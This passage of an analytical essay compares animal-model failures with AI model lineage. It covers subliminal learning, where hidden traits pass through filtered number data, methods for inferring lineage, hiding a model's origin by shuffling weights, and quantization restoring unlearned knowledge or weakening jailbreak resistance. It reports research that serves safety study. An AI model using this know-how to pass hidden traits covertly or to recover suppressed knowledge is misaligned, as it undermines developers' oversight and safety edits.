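The comparison also depends on which people and which rats researchers study. Among 14 human livers, the ability to detoxify the reactive compound varied 58-fold. Rats carry a gene for a much more effective detoxifying enzyme, but they normally make little of the enzyme. Antioxidants such as ethoxyquin make rats produce more of it and make them resistant to aflatoxin. A rat fed ethoxyquin would therefore be a poor stand-in for a human, even though it has the same ancestry as other rats.

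### Compactin: a drug that failed in the wrong animal

Akira Endo and colleagues at the company Sankyo isolated compactin, the first statin, in 1972. It strongly blocked HMG-CoA reductase in cultures of mammalian cells, so they expected it to lower blood cholesterol in animals, but it had virtually no effect in rats. According to Parkkinen and Williamson, Sankyo effectively dropped the drug but allowed Endo to keep studying how it worked.

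Endo's group found that rat livers respond to compactin by making more of the enzyme it blocks, which keeps cholesterol from falling. This suggested that the drug would still work in species that do not compensate in the same way. The group then tested it in dogs and monkeys, whose cholesterol fell significantly. Large randomized trials later showed that newer statins work in people.

Ranking the animals by relatedness to humans would have given the wrong answer. Rats are more closely related to humans than dogs are, because the dog lineage split off before the rat and human lineages separated. Rats also have the enzyme that the drug targets, and the drug blocks it. They were misleading because of how their livers regulate that enzyme.

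Rats have the mechanism by which the drug lowers cholesterol, but a second mechanism masks it by cancelling its effect. A researcher who measured only blood cholesterol would not detect the first one.

Although the dog was a good model for how people would respond to compactin, it was, like the rat, a poor model for the heart disease that compactin was meant to prevent. In older experiments on whether dietary cholesterol damages arteries, rabbits developed the disease but dogs and rats resisted it.

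Parkkinen and Williamson recommend testing a drug in several species that differ in relevant ways. If the results agree, the peculiarities of any one species are unlikely to explain them. If they disagree, the researcher should find out why, as Endo did with the rats, because the reason may reveal a masking mechanism to look for in humans. Even if the results agree, humans may have a masking mechanism that none of the tested animals has.

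### TGN1412: a matching receptor and a different outcome

TGN1412 is an antibody that binds to CD28, a receptor on T cells, the white blood cells that help direct immune responses. A T cell normally needs a signal through another receptor before it responds strongly, but TGN1412 activates T cells with almost no such signal. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to use it to treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases. In preclinical tests, it mainly expanded populations of cells that include regulatory T cells, which restrain immune reactions, without detectable toxic effects.

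The safety tests used cynomolgus and rhesus monkeys because the part of CD28 that lies outside the cell, where the antibody binds, is the same in these monkeys as in humans. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* later confirmed this match in 25 monkeys. The trial's planners gave volunteers 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of the highest dose that had caused no observed harm in monkeys.

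On March 13, 2006, six healthy men in London received the drug and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the men in intensive care, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that all six who received the drug had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with lung injury, kidney failure and abnormal blood clotting. Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

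Suntharalingam and colleagues report that all six participants survived, as do Emens, Butterfield and colleagues (2016) in *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. Parkkinen and Williamson mistakenly write that one died. *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody engineering, reports that some of the men suffered permanent injury.

The men's immune systems had released a flood of cytokines, the signaling proteins immune cells use to activate one another. *Primate testing of TGN1412* (Pallardy and Hünig, 2010) summarizes the leading explanation as "right target, wrong cell". It concerns effector memory T cells, which the body builds up through repeated exposure to infections. These cells carry CD28 in humans, but in macaques, the group that includes both test species, T cells lose CD28 as they develop into this type. TGN1412 could therefore trigger the cells in the volunteers but could not bind to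 the same cells in the monkeys.

Other differences between monkeys and humans may have contributed. The study of 25 monkeys also found three in the part of CD28 that crosses the cell membrane, and monkey T cells lacked a calcium response to the drug. *Living in LALA land?* argues that researchers have underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which binds to a different set of receptors. If any of these explanations is right, comparing the binding site on CD28 in monkeys and humans could not have revealed the danger.

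Parkkinen and Williamson treat this as masking. The drug acts on the immune system by more than one route. It calms the immune response through regulatory T cells and inflames it through effector memory T cells. The monkeys lacked the inflammatory route, so researchers saw only the mild effects of the calming one. In the volunteers, the inflammatory route overwhelmed the calming one. Researchers could not have discovered this additional route in humans by studying only the mechanism that monkeys and humans share, however well they understood it.

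The case also shows how comparative process tracing can fail. The developers compared the species at a plausible stage, the binding of the drug to its receptor, and found a match. But they missed that the species differ in which cells carry the receptor.

Tests on human cells missed the danger too. Emens and colleagues report that human blood cells did not release cytokines when researchers first exposed them to TGN1412. Researchers later got a response by first packing the cells densely together, which restored a low level of activation that T cells lose while circulating in the blood. Judging by those experiments, a first dose set at the smallest amount expected to have any biological effect would have been 200 times lower than the one the volunteers received.

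### The same trait from a changed mechanism

In the compactin and TGN1412 cases, the species shared an important part but responded differently. Related species can also keep the same trait while the mechanism behind it changes. True and Haag (2001) named this developmental system drift in *Developmental System Drift and Flexibility in Evolutionary Trajectories*.

Drift is possible because natural selection acts on what an organism can do, and more than one mechanism can often produce the same ability. Suppose that two genes can each trigger the growth of an organ, and that a species relies mostly on the first. If mutations gradually strengthen the second, the species can later lose the first without losing the organ. A related species may still rely mostly on the first gene. The organ is then homologous in the two species, but different genes trigger its growth.

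The nematode worms *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus* inherited the vulva, the opening through which they lay eggs, from a common ancestor, and both form it from the same three precursor cells. But the main signal that starts the process comes from the EGF family of signaling proteins in *C. elegans* and from the Wnt family in *P. pacificus*. A biologist who knew only about the shared ancestry and precursor cells would reasonably, but wrongly, have expected the signal to be the same.

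Because of drift, a biologist using the two-step inference may be right that the ancestor had a trait and that the target species kept it, but wrong about how the target species produces it. The limits on variation that Parkkinen and Williamson describe are also looser for the mechanism than for the trait, because the mechanism can change in any way that keeps the organism viable.

The enzymes that activate aflatoxin differ between species in a similar way, although Eaton and colleagues do not call this drift and there is no sign that selection favored the ability to activate a poison. Rats and humans both convert aflatoxin into the same reactive compound. Eaton and colleagues conclude that, at the low concentrations people get from food, the enzyme CYP1A2 carries out most of this conversion in the human liver. Another group had attributed it mainly to CYP3A4, but tested only much higher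 concentrations. In rats, CYP1A2 appears to contribute little, and the most likely candidate is CYP3A2, the rat counterpart of CYP3A4. If that is right, a drug that blocks CYP1A2 could protect people from aflatoxin but appear ineffective in rats, even though the rat is the better model of how aflatoxin causes cancer.

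## Where AI lineage resembles biological descent and where it does not

Animal species are related only through descent from common ancestors, whereas "lineage" covers at least four kinds of relation between AI models. An investigator's reasons for expecting a shared mechanism differ greatly depending on the kind of relation.

| Relation | What the two models have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
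| Same weights, different safeguards | Every weight | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Inherited weights, further training | The weights from which the later training started | Llama-2-7B and its chat version |
| Repeated recipe | Architecture, data and procedure, but no weights | Two Pythia models with different seeds |
| Training on another model's outputs | Text or probabilities that one of them produced | A student trained from scratch to imitate a teacher |

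Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes them as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Any mechanism in the weights of one is therefore also in the other, and no argument from ancestry is needed. They can still behave differently, since a safeguard may block an answer that the weights would otherwise produce. This is the simplest form of masking, and it makes a test that finds no failure in Fable poor evidence about Mythos.

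Two models can be related in more than one of these ways. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, inherited weights from the original and was also trained by distillation.

### What a name or version number leaves out

Version numbers and names don't reliably show how AI models are related. A step from version 5.1 to 5.2 could mean a few more weeks of post-training or an entirely new pretraining run. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B with ten public models, including Vicuna-7B, which is built on Llama-2's weights despite having no "Llama" in its name, and OpenLLaMA-7B, which shares the name and architecture but was trained independently.

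Developers who publish on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, can name a model's parent on its model card, the page that describes it, but this documentation helps only when it is accurate. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the entry is optional and that the platform has no way to check it. The parent may be missing or wrong without any dishonesty, for instance because a third party re-uploaded the model.

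Even models built for research on random seeds have been mislabeled. PolyPythia, an extension of the Pythia suite, includes some models that are supposed to differ from the original only in their random starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that these models had not used different starting weights, and had to train two replacements. Anyone who had used the released models to measure the effect of new starting weights would have found them similar, but that similarity would not have shown that the effect was small.

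### Copied weights as a common cause

Levy and Currie think that inference from shared ancestry is nearly unique to biology, though they mention languages and other cultural products as possible exceptions. They contrast it with theoretical modeling, such as Vito Volterra's equations for populations of predators and prey. Volterra built his model himself, so he could apply it to the fish of the Adriatic only by arguing that it had the same key features as the real fishery. Biologists who generalize from fruit flies to other insects can skip most of that comparison because the insects share a common ancestry.

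Models with inherited weights are a stronger exception. The inference works in biology because traits pass faithfully from ancestor to descendant, and fine-tuning begins with an exact copy of the parent's weights. The later changes are often small. Thakur and Khoury devised a score for how much of their distinctive weight structure two models share. Identical models score 1 and unrelated models about 0. In small language models of the GPT-2 type, the average score was 0.98 between a parent and a child given one more pass of training, and 0.003 between independently trained models. The score compares only weights, and a small change in weights can sometimes change a behavior considerably. But as a common cause of the traits two descendants share, copied weights are at least as faithful as heredity.

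An AI model's ancestor is also often still available. Biologists have to reconstruct the last common ancestor of rats and humans from living species. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) note in *PhyloLM* that the common ancestors of language models are not extinct and can be included in the same study as their descendants. For example, Mistral 7B is the parent of both OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha, and anyone can download all three.

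Suppose A and B are both fine-tuned from a base model P, and an investigator has traced A's failure to a mechanism M. The investigator can look for M in P directly, which replaces the weaker step of the biologist's two-step inference, guessing from A whether the ancestor had M. If P has M, B started out with it, and the only open question is whether B's own training removed or masked it. If P lacks M, then M arose in A's line after the split, and descent from P gives no reason to expect it in B.

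Checking the ancestor, P, for the mechanism can be difficult in practice. If P is a base model, a failure that shows up in conversation may be hard to provoke, so the investigator might have to search for the mechanism with a probe or by patching, without the behavior as a guide. For commercial models, usually only the developer has access to the ancestor.

### A repeated recipe copies no parts

When a developer repeats a training recipe from a new random start, the new model inherits no components from the old one. If both models end up with the same mechanism, it must have developed separately in each run. Biologists would call such a mechanism homoplastic, like the wings of bats and birds.

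The reason to expect similar results is then that similar pressures acted on both models, as they presumably did when previous-token heads formed in every Pythia model that Trott examined. Whether this argument applies to a particular failure depends on what caused it. A faulty reward or a systematic error in the data will push every run in the same direction, but nothing comparable pushes other runs toward a quirk that arose from the order of one run's training examples.

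Similar training pressures are also better evidence that two models share a failure than that they fail by the same mechanism. Training rewards outputs, and different internal mechanisms may produce the same output, just as different mechanisms produce the vulva in the two nematode worms.

Organisms inherit DNA, which resembles a set of instructions, and each embryo builds its organs afresh. In that respect, repeating a training recipe is closer to heredity than copying weights is. But Levy and Currie's justification rests on how reliably traits recur in descendants, whatever the means. Biologists have ample evidence that development rebuilds the same heart in each generation. Whether a training recipe rebuilds the same circuit with each new seed has to be tested, and the answer may differ between circuits.

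When two models are trained separately with the same recipe, a better comparison is the "circumstantial" inference that Hodgkin and Huxley made about nerve impulses, which starts from broad similarities and does not require shared ancestry. The evidence might be that both models fail on the same prompts, or that the same intervention changes both in the same way. The shared recipe is a reason to collect such evidence but cannot replace it.

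### Changes that developers choose

Genetic mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs, and selection acts on them afterwards, whereas developers change a model for a purpose that many other developers share.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) arranges 1.86 million models from Hugging Face into family trees. One of the smaller trees begins with a Granite model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model has eighteen children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized, but only two of the eighteen have children of their own.

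The researchers used each model's metadata as a stand-in for DNA. This metadata is structured text that records the model's license, languages, task and other attributes. They turned it into vectors that give more weight to rarer terms, and measured the similarity of two models by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. They restricted the comparison to links made by fine-tuning.

Models from one family were much more alike than models paired at random. But siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) were more like each other than like the parent. One comparison among groups of four related models had the opposite result.

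Random mutation alone would not make siblings closer to each other than to their parent. Suppose each child equals its parent plus its own random change, with an average squared size of v. The average squared distance is then v between parent and child, but 2v between siblings, because two independent changes separate them. If every child also undergoes the same change c, this adds |c|² to the average squared distance between parent and child and nothing to the distance between siblings. Siblings are therefore closer to each other than to their parent when the shared change is larger than the typical individual change (|c|² > v).

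Laufer and colleagues found that individual traits often change in the same direction from parent to child. In 320,065 parent-child pairs, the license changed 15% of the time. The researchers could rank the 20 most common licenses so that 84% of these changes ran in one direction, mostly from restrictive or commercial licenses toward permissive ones. The task changed in 23% of pairs, and these changes followed an even stricter order. Child models listed fewer languages than their parents and drifted toward English. Their model cards were about half as long, and about 30% of derivative models had cards with wording that indicates they were generated automatically.

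All of these traits come from descriptions of the models. A developer can change a license without changing the weights, and a software tool that fills in the same template for every fine-tuned model will make sibling models look alike. The study therefore provides good evidence about developers' habits but very little about the models' circuits.

If many developers fine-tune a base model on the same popular dataset, the sibling models may acquire a common flaw that the parent never had. An investigator who finds the same failure in two siblings should therefore test the parent before assuming that they inherited it. If the parent lacks the flaw, the dataset is the next thing to check.

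Evolution tends to conserve the mechanisms an organism depends on, whereas developers usually try to remove the failures they know about before the next release. Known failures are therefore among the traits least likely to pass unchanged from one version to the next, even when nearly everything else does. But a developer's fix may only mask the mechanism behind the failure.

### Merging and distillation

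Bacteria pick up genes from unrelated microbes, and Levy and Currie report that some microbiologists therefore doubt that findings about *E. coli* generalize to other single-celled organisms. Model developers can mix lines of descent in two similar ways.

Developers can merge two or more models into one, for example by averaging their weights. Laufer and colleagues compare this to sexual reproduction. They left merges out of their similarity analysis because a model with several parents does not fit in a simple family tree, and they found merges considerably rarer than other ways of deriving a model. An investigator studying a merged model has several lines of descent to check, since a mechanism from any parent may have survived the merge, or the merge may have broken it. Thakur and Khoury's score can show that a merged model shares some ancestry with another model, but not which parts it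 inherited.

The other way is distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher. The student can simply imitate text that the teacher wrote, or it can learn the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry much more information. A student that starts from random weights inherits none of the teacher's weights. Thakur and Khoury distilled several small students this way. The students' top predictions agreed with their teachers' more often, by 1.4 percentage points, but their lineage scores averaged 0.002, about the same as for unrelated models.

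Distillation can pass on a behavior without passing on the parts of the teacher model that produced it. Subliminal learning shows that it can also pass on traits the training text doesn't display, so a developer can't rely on filtering the text to keep an unwanted trait out.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data that appear unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

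1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love an animal, such as wolves, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything besides correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000.
3. They fine-tune a student on these answers. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

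Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before the training. Afterward, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of its answers with its default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation.

The effect was fragile. The student in the best case had trained with a prompt that introduced it as Qwen, and when the researchers tested it with an empty prompt, it mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. The strength of the effect also depended on the settings of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

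Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared starting point of teacher and student, and they found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights. A simplified version of the explanation goes as follows. Let both models start with weights θ, and let the teacher's trait consist of a small change d, so that its weights are θ + d. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The inner product of this movement with d is a positive multiple of

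d·(JᵀJd) = |Jd|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at worst sideways, even if the input is a list of numbers and the trait concerns animals. If the student starts from other weights, it has a different J and the guarantee no longer holds.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that instructing a teacher model to love an animal acts on it much like a steering vector. Fine-tuning a student on numbers the teacher writes gives the student a vector that points in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while it wrote the numbers, students trained on them acquired almost none of the trait. When they reset the student's activations along its own vector to their original values, more than half of the trait disappeared.

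This bears on the presumption because the student acquired a mechanism along with the behavior. It also suggests why the transfer works so much better between copies. Adding the vector has a side effect on how a model picks numbers, and this effect varies by model. Qwen's vector for a trait helped predict the numbers Qwen wrote under the influence of that trait, while the corresponding vector from OLMo, an unrelated model, made those predictions worse.

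Tang and colleagues have since shown that a student can pick up a teacher's preference for an animal without sharing the teacher's base model. They trained students on number sequences from teachers with the same base model or a different one, and paired each student with a control trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. They counted the students whose preference for the animal was higher than any control's.

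| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
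| OLMo, different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

"Starting weights" are the random weights a model has before pretraining. Sharing them clearly helped a trait pass between Pythia models. It made no difference for OLMo models, where transfer was noticeably stronger only between copies of the same finished model. A trait passes far more easily between models with inherited weights than between two training runs that use the same recipe, but it can pass between any of these pairs.

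The researchers disagree about other conditions. Tang and colleagues found the effect when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, contrary to Nief and colleagues. They also found it with a simple training algorithm that Blank and colleagues had thought could not produce it. Differences in the size and kind of the models may explain some of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues caution that their strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that made the student worse at language in general.

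Copies had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In that setting, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Part of the reason is that the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. When the researchers dropped these names from the training signal in one version of the method, the transfer fell sharply.

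The smallest Pythia model in these experiments passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them.

Preferences for animals are harmless and easy to measure, and more complex failures may not pass from teacher to student in the same way. But a developer can't rule out that a student shares its teacher's flaw just by reading the training data, especially if the two started as the same model.

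### Inferring lineage from outputs

Developers often don't disclose how they made a model, so researchers have looked for ways to infer which other models it is related to. Some methods use only the text that models produce.

PhyloLM, the method of Yax and colleagues, borrows its mathematics from population genetics. A gene can come in several variants, called alleles, and geneticists compare two populations by how common each allele is in each of them. Yax and colleagues treat a language model as a population, a context (the opening of a text) as a gene, and the tokens that may come next as its alleles. Let P₁(a|g) be the probability that model 1 continues context g with token a. The similarity of two models is

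S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √( Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)² ),

where each sum runs over all contexts and tokens. The distance is D = −log S. It is zero if the models have identical probabilities, and grows without limit as their continuations cease to overlap.

For example, a single context might have two possible continuations, "cat" and "dog". If model 1 gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and model 2 gives them 0.6 and 0.4, then the models' similarity S is 0.94 and their distance D is 0.06. A third model with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 has a similarity of 0.35 to model 1 and a distance of 1.05 from it.

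The contexts must be ones that models continue somewhat differently. Every model will continue "May the force be with" in the same way, so that context can't help tell models apart. Yax and colleagues used solutions to mathematics and coding problems, cut off partway through, as contexts. They found that 128 contexts with 32 samples each gave a good balance between precision and the amount of sampling required. When models divide text into different tokens, the method compares the first four characters of each continuation instead.

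The researchers applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models and used a standard algorithm from genetics to turn the distances into trees. For five descendants of Mistral 7B with known histories, the method recovered the correct tree from the mathematics contexts but put the root in the wrong place with the coding contexts. Across all models, most families formed clear clusters. But OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models ended up close together, although they come from different developers and share no weights. Each developer had used a version of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, as training data. A short distance can therefore reflect similar data as well as inherited weights.

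Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, apply a related idea to 305 models. They give each model 600 prompts, convert every answer into a vector that represents its meaning, join the vectors end to end and compress the result into a short list of numbers. They call this list the model's DNA. By their definition, the distance between the DNA of two models must lie within fixed multiples of the distance d between the models' outputs:

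c₁d ≤ DNA distance ≤ c₂d.

A model's DNA is a summary of its behavior, so two models with similar DNA will behave similarly by definition. Wu and colleagues call this property genetic determinism, but biologists would have to discover that certain genes lead to certain traits.

It is circular to infer shared lineage from similar behavior and then use that lineage as evidence that two models fail by the same mechanism. Suppose an investigator finds that models A and B give similar answers, infers that they are related, and then cites the relationship as a reason to expect B to behave like A. This counts one observation twice, because the only evidence for the relationship was that the two models behave alike.

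Output-based methods are still useful for prediction. Yax and colleagues used PhyloLM's distances to predict models' scores on six benchmarks, and the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.68 on average, even for model families the predictor had not seen. An investigator who finds a failure in A could reasonably test its closest neighbor, B, first. The similarity may also suggest a relationship that other evidence can confirm. Until that evidence is found, the similarity supports a guess about B's behavior but gives almost no additional reason to expect the same mechanism.

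### Inferring lineage from weights and fine-tuning

Thakur and Khoury's test avoids circular reasoning because it does not require running the models. It uses the feedforward part of each layer, which multiplies the activations by one matrix, W_in, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W_out. The test has four steps.

1. For each layer of both models, multiply the two matrices to get M = W_out W_in.
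2. Subtract the part of M that is a multiple of the identity matrix. Training produces this part in every model of this type, so it carries no information about ancestry.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between what is left of each layer in one model and its best match in the other, and average over the layers.
4. Compare the average with the highest score that the reference model gets against models known to be independent of it. A higher score indicates common ancestry.

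Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle the hidden units in each layer without changing what the model computes. Shuffling with a permutation matrix P turns W_in into P W_in and W_out into W_out Pᵀ. Because PᵀP is the identity, the product M = W_out W_in stays the same, and so does the score.

Among the public models that Thakur and Khoury compared with Llama-2-7B, the chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama-2 extensively on code, scored 0.336. None of the seven independent models scored above 0.0004. These scores settle whether two models have weights in common, which is premise 2 of the inference. CodeLlama's lower score shows that models related by weight can still diverge widely, but we can't tell from the score whether any particular mechanism was lost in the further training.

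The test requires access to both sets of weights and works only if the models have the same depth and width. It also does not show which model is the parent. This matters because, as Ogawa and colleagues argue, children inherit their parent's weaknesses, but flaws that a child acquires do not pass back to the parent. They cite an experiment in which attacks designed on a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than attacks designed on unrelated models.

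Their own method infers direction from the traces of fine-tuning. Training on a task raises the probability that a model gives to the examples it trained on, and its descendants inherit some of that increase. For a possible parent f and child m, the method computes the average change δ in log-probability from f to m on examples of each task. If f really is the parent, m should have improved on exactly one task, the one that separates them, and stayed about level on the rest. If f is a grandparent, two tasks should show a gain. If f is actually a descendant of m, at least one task should show a loss. The method scores each pair by

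largest δ − max(second-largest δ, |smallest δ|),

and then picks the family tree with the highest total score.

On 25 small trees that Ogawa and colleagues built themselves, this method identified the correct parent 74% of the time using the actual training examples and 56% of the time using new examples from the same sources. Guessing would succeed about one time in six. The method needs access to the models' probabilities, and it assumes that the investigator knows which tasks the developers used and has every model in the tree. It looks for traces of particular training examples in the models' outputs rather than general resemblance, so circularity is much less of a problem if the failure is unrelated to those examples.

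*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses disputes in which one party lies about a model's origin, for instance by presenting its grandparent as its parent. The method subtracts the child's weights from the claimed parent's and adds the difference to the weights the parent started training with. This produces a third model that should contain what fine-tuning altered or erased. If the claim is true, the parent's responses to a set of test inputs should match the combined responses of the child and this third model. The check requires all three sets of weights, which outsiders rarely have. A commercial model's developer has them, but also has training records that would make the check unnecessary.

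## Quantization and pruning

Two versions of a model can differ even without further training. A developer may make a finished model cheaper to run by quantizing it or by pruning it, which means setting some weights to zero or switching off whole components. When Thakur and Khoury compressed small GPT-2 models, their weight comparison perfectly separated the copies from unrelated models, even where pruning had removed 70% of the weights. Shared lineage is therefore clear here, and the open question is premise 4, whether compression altered or masked the mechanism.

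### Rounding to a grid

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.1, and fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so quantization erases the difference between the parent and the fine-tuned model at that weight. If fine-tuning had moved the weight to 0.36, it would round to 0.4, and quantization would increase the difference from 0.04 to 0.1.

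The number of bits N determines the size of the step. In a common scheme it is

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where max|w| is the largest weight in the block that shares the grid. If that weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits but only 0.00625 at 8 bits. On the finer grid, 0.32 and 0.34 land three steps apart.

When quantization rounds weights to a grid with step size Δ, a change smaller than Δ survives only if it crosses the boundary between two grid points. For weights spread evenly over the grid, a change of size δ does so with probability δ/Δ, so a change of 0.02 has a 20% chance of surviving on a grid with a step of 0.1. Rounding therefore tends to keep the large structure that a model inherited and erase small later edits. If one of those edits repaired an inherited fault, the quantized model may revert toward its parent and show the fault again.

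### Removed knowledge that comes back

The clearest example comes from machine unlearning, further training meant to make a model forget particular text, such as private or copyrighted material. Most methods change the weights very little, because larger changes damage the model's other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied six methods to models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then quantized the resulting models. With the methods designed to also protect other knowledge, the models at full precision retained on average 21% of what they were meant to forget, but after quantization to 4 bits they retained 83%.

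The 83% figure should be interpreted with care. In one of the paper's examples, recall of Harry Potter passages rises from 13% to 89%, but the 89% is relative to a quantized copy of the original model, which had itself lost some of the text. Relative to the full-precision original, recall rises to 76%.

One method's scores on the news articles show the reversal more directly. They measure on a scale from 0 to 100 how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

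| Model | Articles to forget, full precision | Articles to forget, 4 bits | Articles to keep, full precision | Articles to keep, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| After unlearning | 28.9 | 50.1 | 34.2 | 47.7 |
| Retrained without the articles to forget | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |

Quantization barely changed how well the retrained model answered questions about the articles to forget, so rounding does not create such knowledge by itself. But 4-bit quantization brought the unlearned model close to the quantized original on both sets of articles, and restored knowledge that unlearning had accidentally damaged. At 8 bits, the unlearned model behaved much as it did at full precision. GPTQ and AWQ, two quantizers that choose the rounded values more carefully, gave nearly the same 4-bit results as simple rounding.

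*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) found that unlearning moved the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by an average of 0.0000297, while adjacent 4-bit values were about 0.268 apart. A shift of 0.0000297 has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of crossing a rounding boundary, and more than 99.9% of the weights did round to the same value as before unlearning. Many quantizers use a separate grid for each small group of weights, so somewhat more of the change would probably survive in practice.

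Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They found that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow valley of the loss landscape, where forgetting holds only for almost exactly the current weights. A small change to the weights can then bring the knowledge back, even if it doesn't erase the edit.

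An experiment by Khan and Sohel (2026) in *DurableUn* fits this explanation better. They confined the unlearning edit in Llama-3-8B to a LoRA adapter and rounded the adapter on a grid scaled to its own weights, which cannot wipe out the whole edit. With one method, accuracy on the forgotten questions still rose from 2.8% to 26.2% at 4 bits, while accuracy on other questions hardly changed. This recovery did not occur when they merged the adapter into the model and used a different 4-bit format. Their claim that 8-bit rounding is harmless rests on a test that was probably faulty, since it gave zero accuracy even for models that had scored above 50% at full precision.

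Under either explanation, unlearning had masked the knowledge rather than removed it. If a developer repairs a fault in A by light fine-tuning, tests the repaired version B at full precision and ships it at 4 bits, the shipped copy may fail as A did. In that case, the presumption that A and B fail by the same mechanism would predict the shipped copy's behavior better than the developer's test.

Some unlearning methods reduce or avoid this reversal. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to only the most relevant parts of the model, which cut 4-bit recall of Harry Potter passages from 70.9 to 16.1 for one method. The score on material the model was meant to keep also fell, from 50.4 to 34.9. *KUDA* (2026), a method that changes the model's internal representations of the unwanted knowledge, showed no consistent recovery of that knowledge at 8 or 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning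 via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that unlearning through LoRA adapters, merged before quantization, also persists better at 4 bits.

Most of this evidence concerns memorized text. For safety training, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that moderate quantization sometimes makes models harder to jailbreak, while excessive quantization makes them easier to jailbreak.

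Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes weights more than unlearning does, so rounding erases less of the change. But the resulting behavior can change even when the weight update survives. *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (2026) studied fine-tuned models that leak personal data. GPTQ kept the fine-tuning update almost intact, yet the researchers could extract none of 100 memorized items from the quantized model. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) studied models that had picked up a preference for pandas through subliminal learning. Two 4-bit quantizers preserved more than 99% of the fine-tuning change, but one strengthened the preference and the other weakened it.

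### Equal accuracy, different answers

Developers usually judge a compressed model by its average score, which can stay the same while individual answers change. If compression turns 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right on a test of 1,000 questions, accuracy is unchanged but 8% of the answers have flipped. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) found that most quantization methods kept accuracy within 1% of the original, yet flips were common. At 4 bits, 3% to 8% of Llama-2-70B's answers flipped. Flips were generally more common in smaller models and on harder tasks.

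Many of these answers were probably close calls. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work in which quantization reduced confidence most on questions where the full model's confidence was already low. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that 4-bit quantization flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers, although the underlying yes/no scores could shift even when the answer stayed the same.

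A quantized model may therefore fail where its parent does not. In that case, it still uses the parent's mechanism, but a small numerical error has changed the outcome of a close decision.

### Telling numerical error from a lost mechanism

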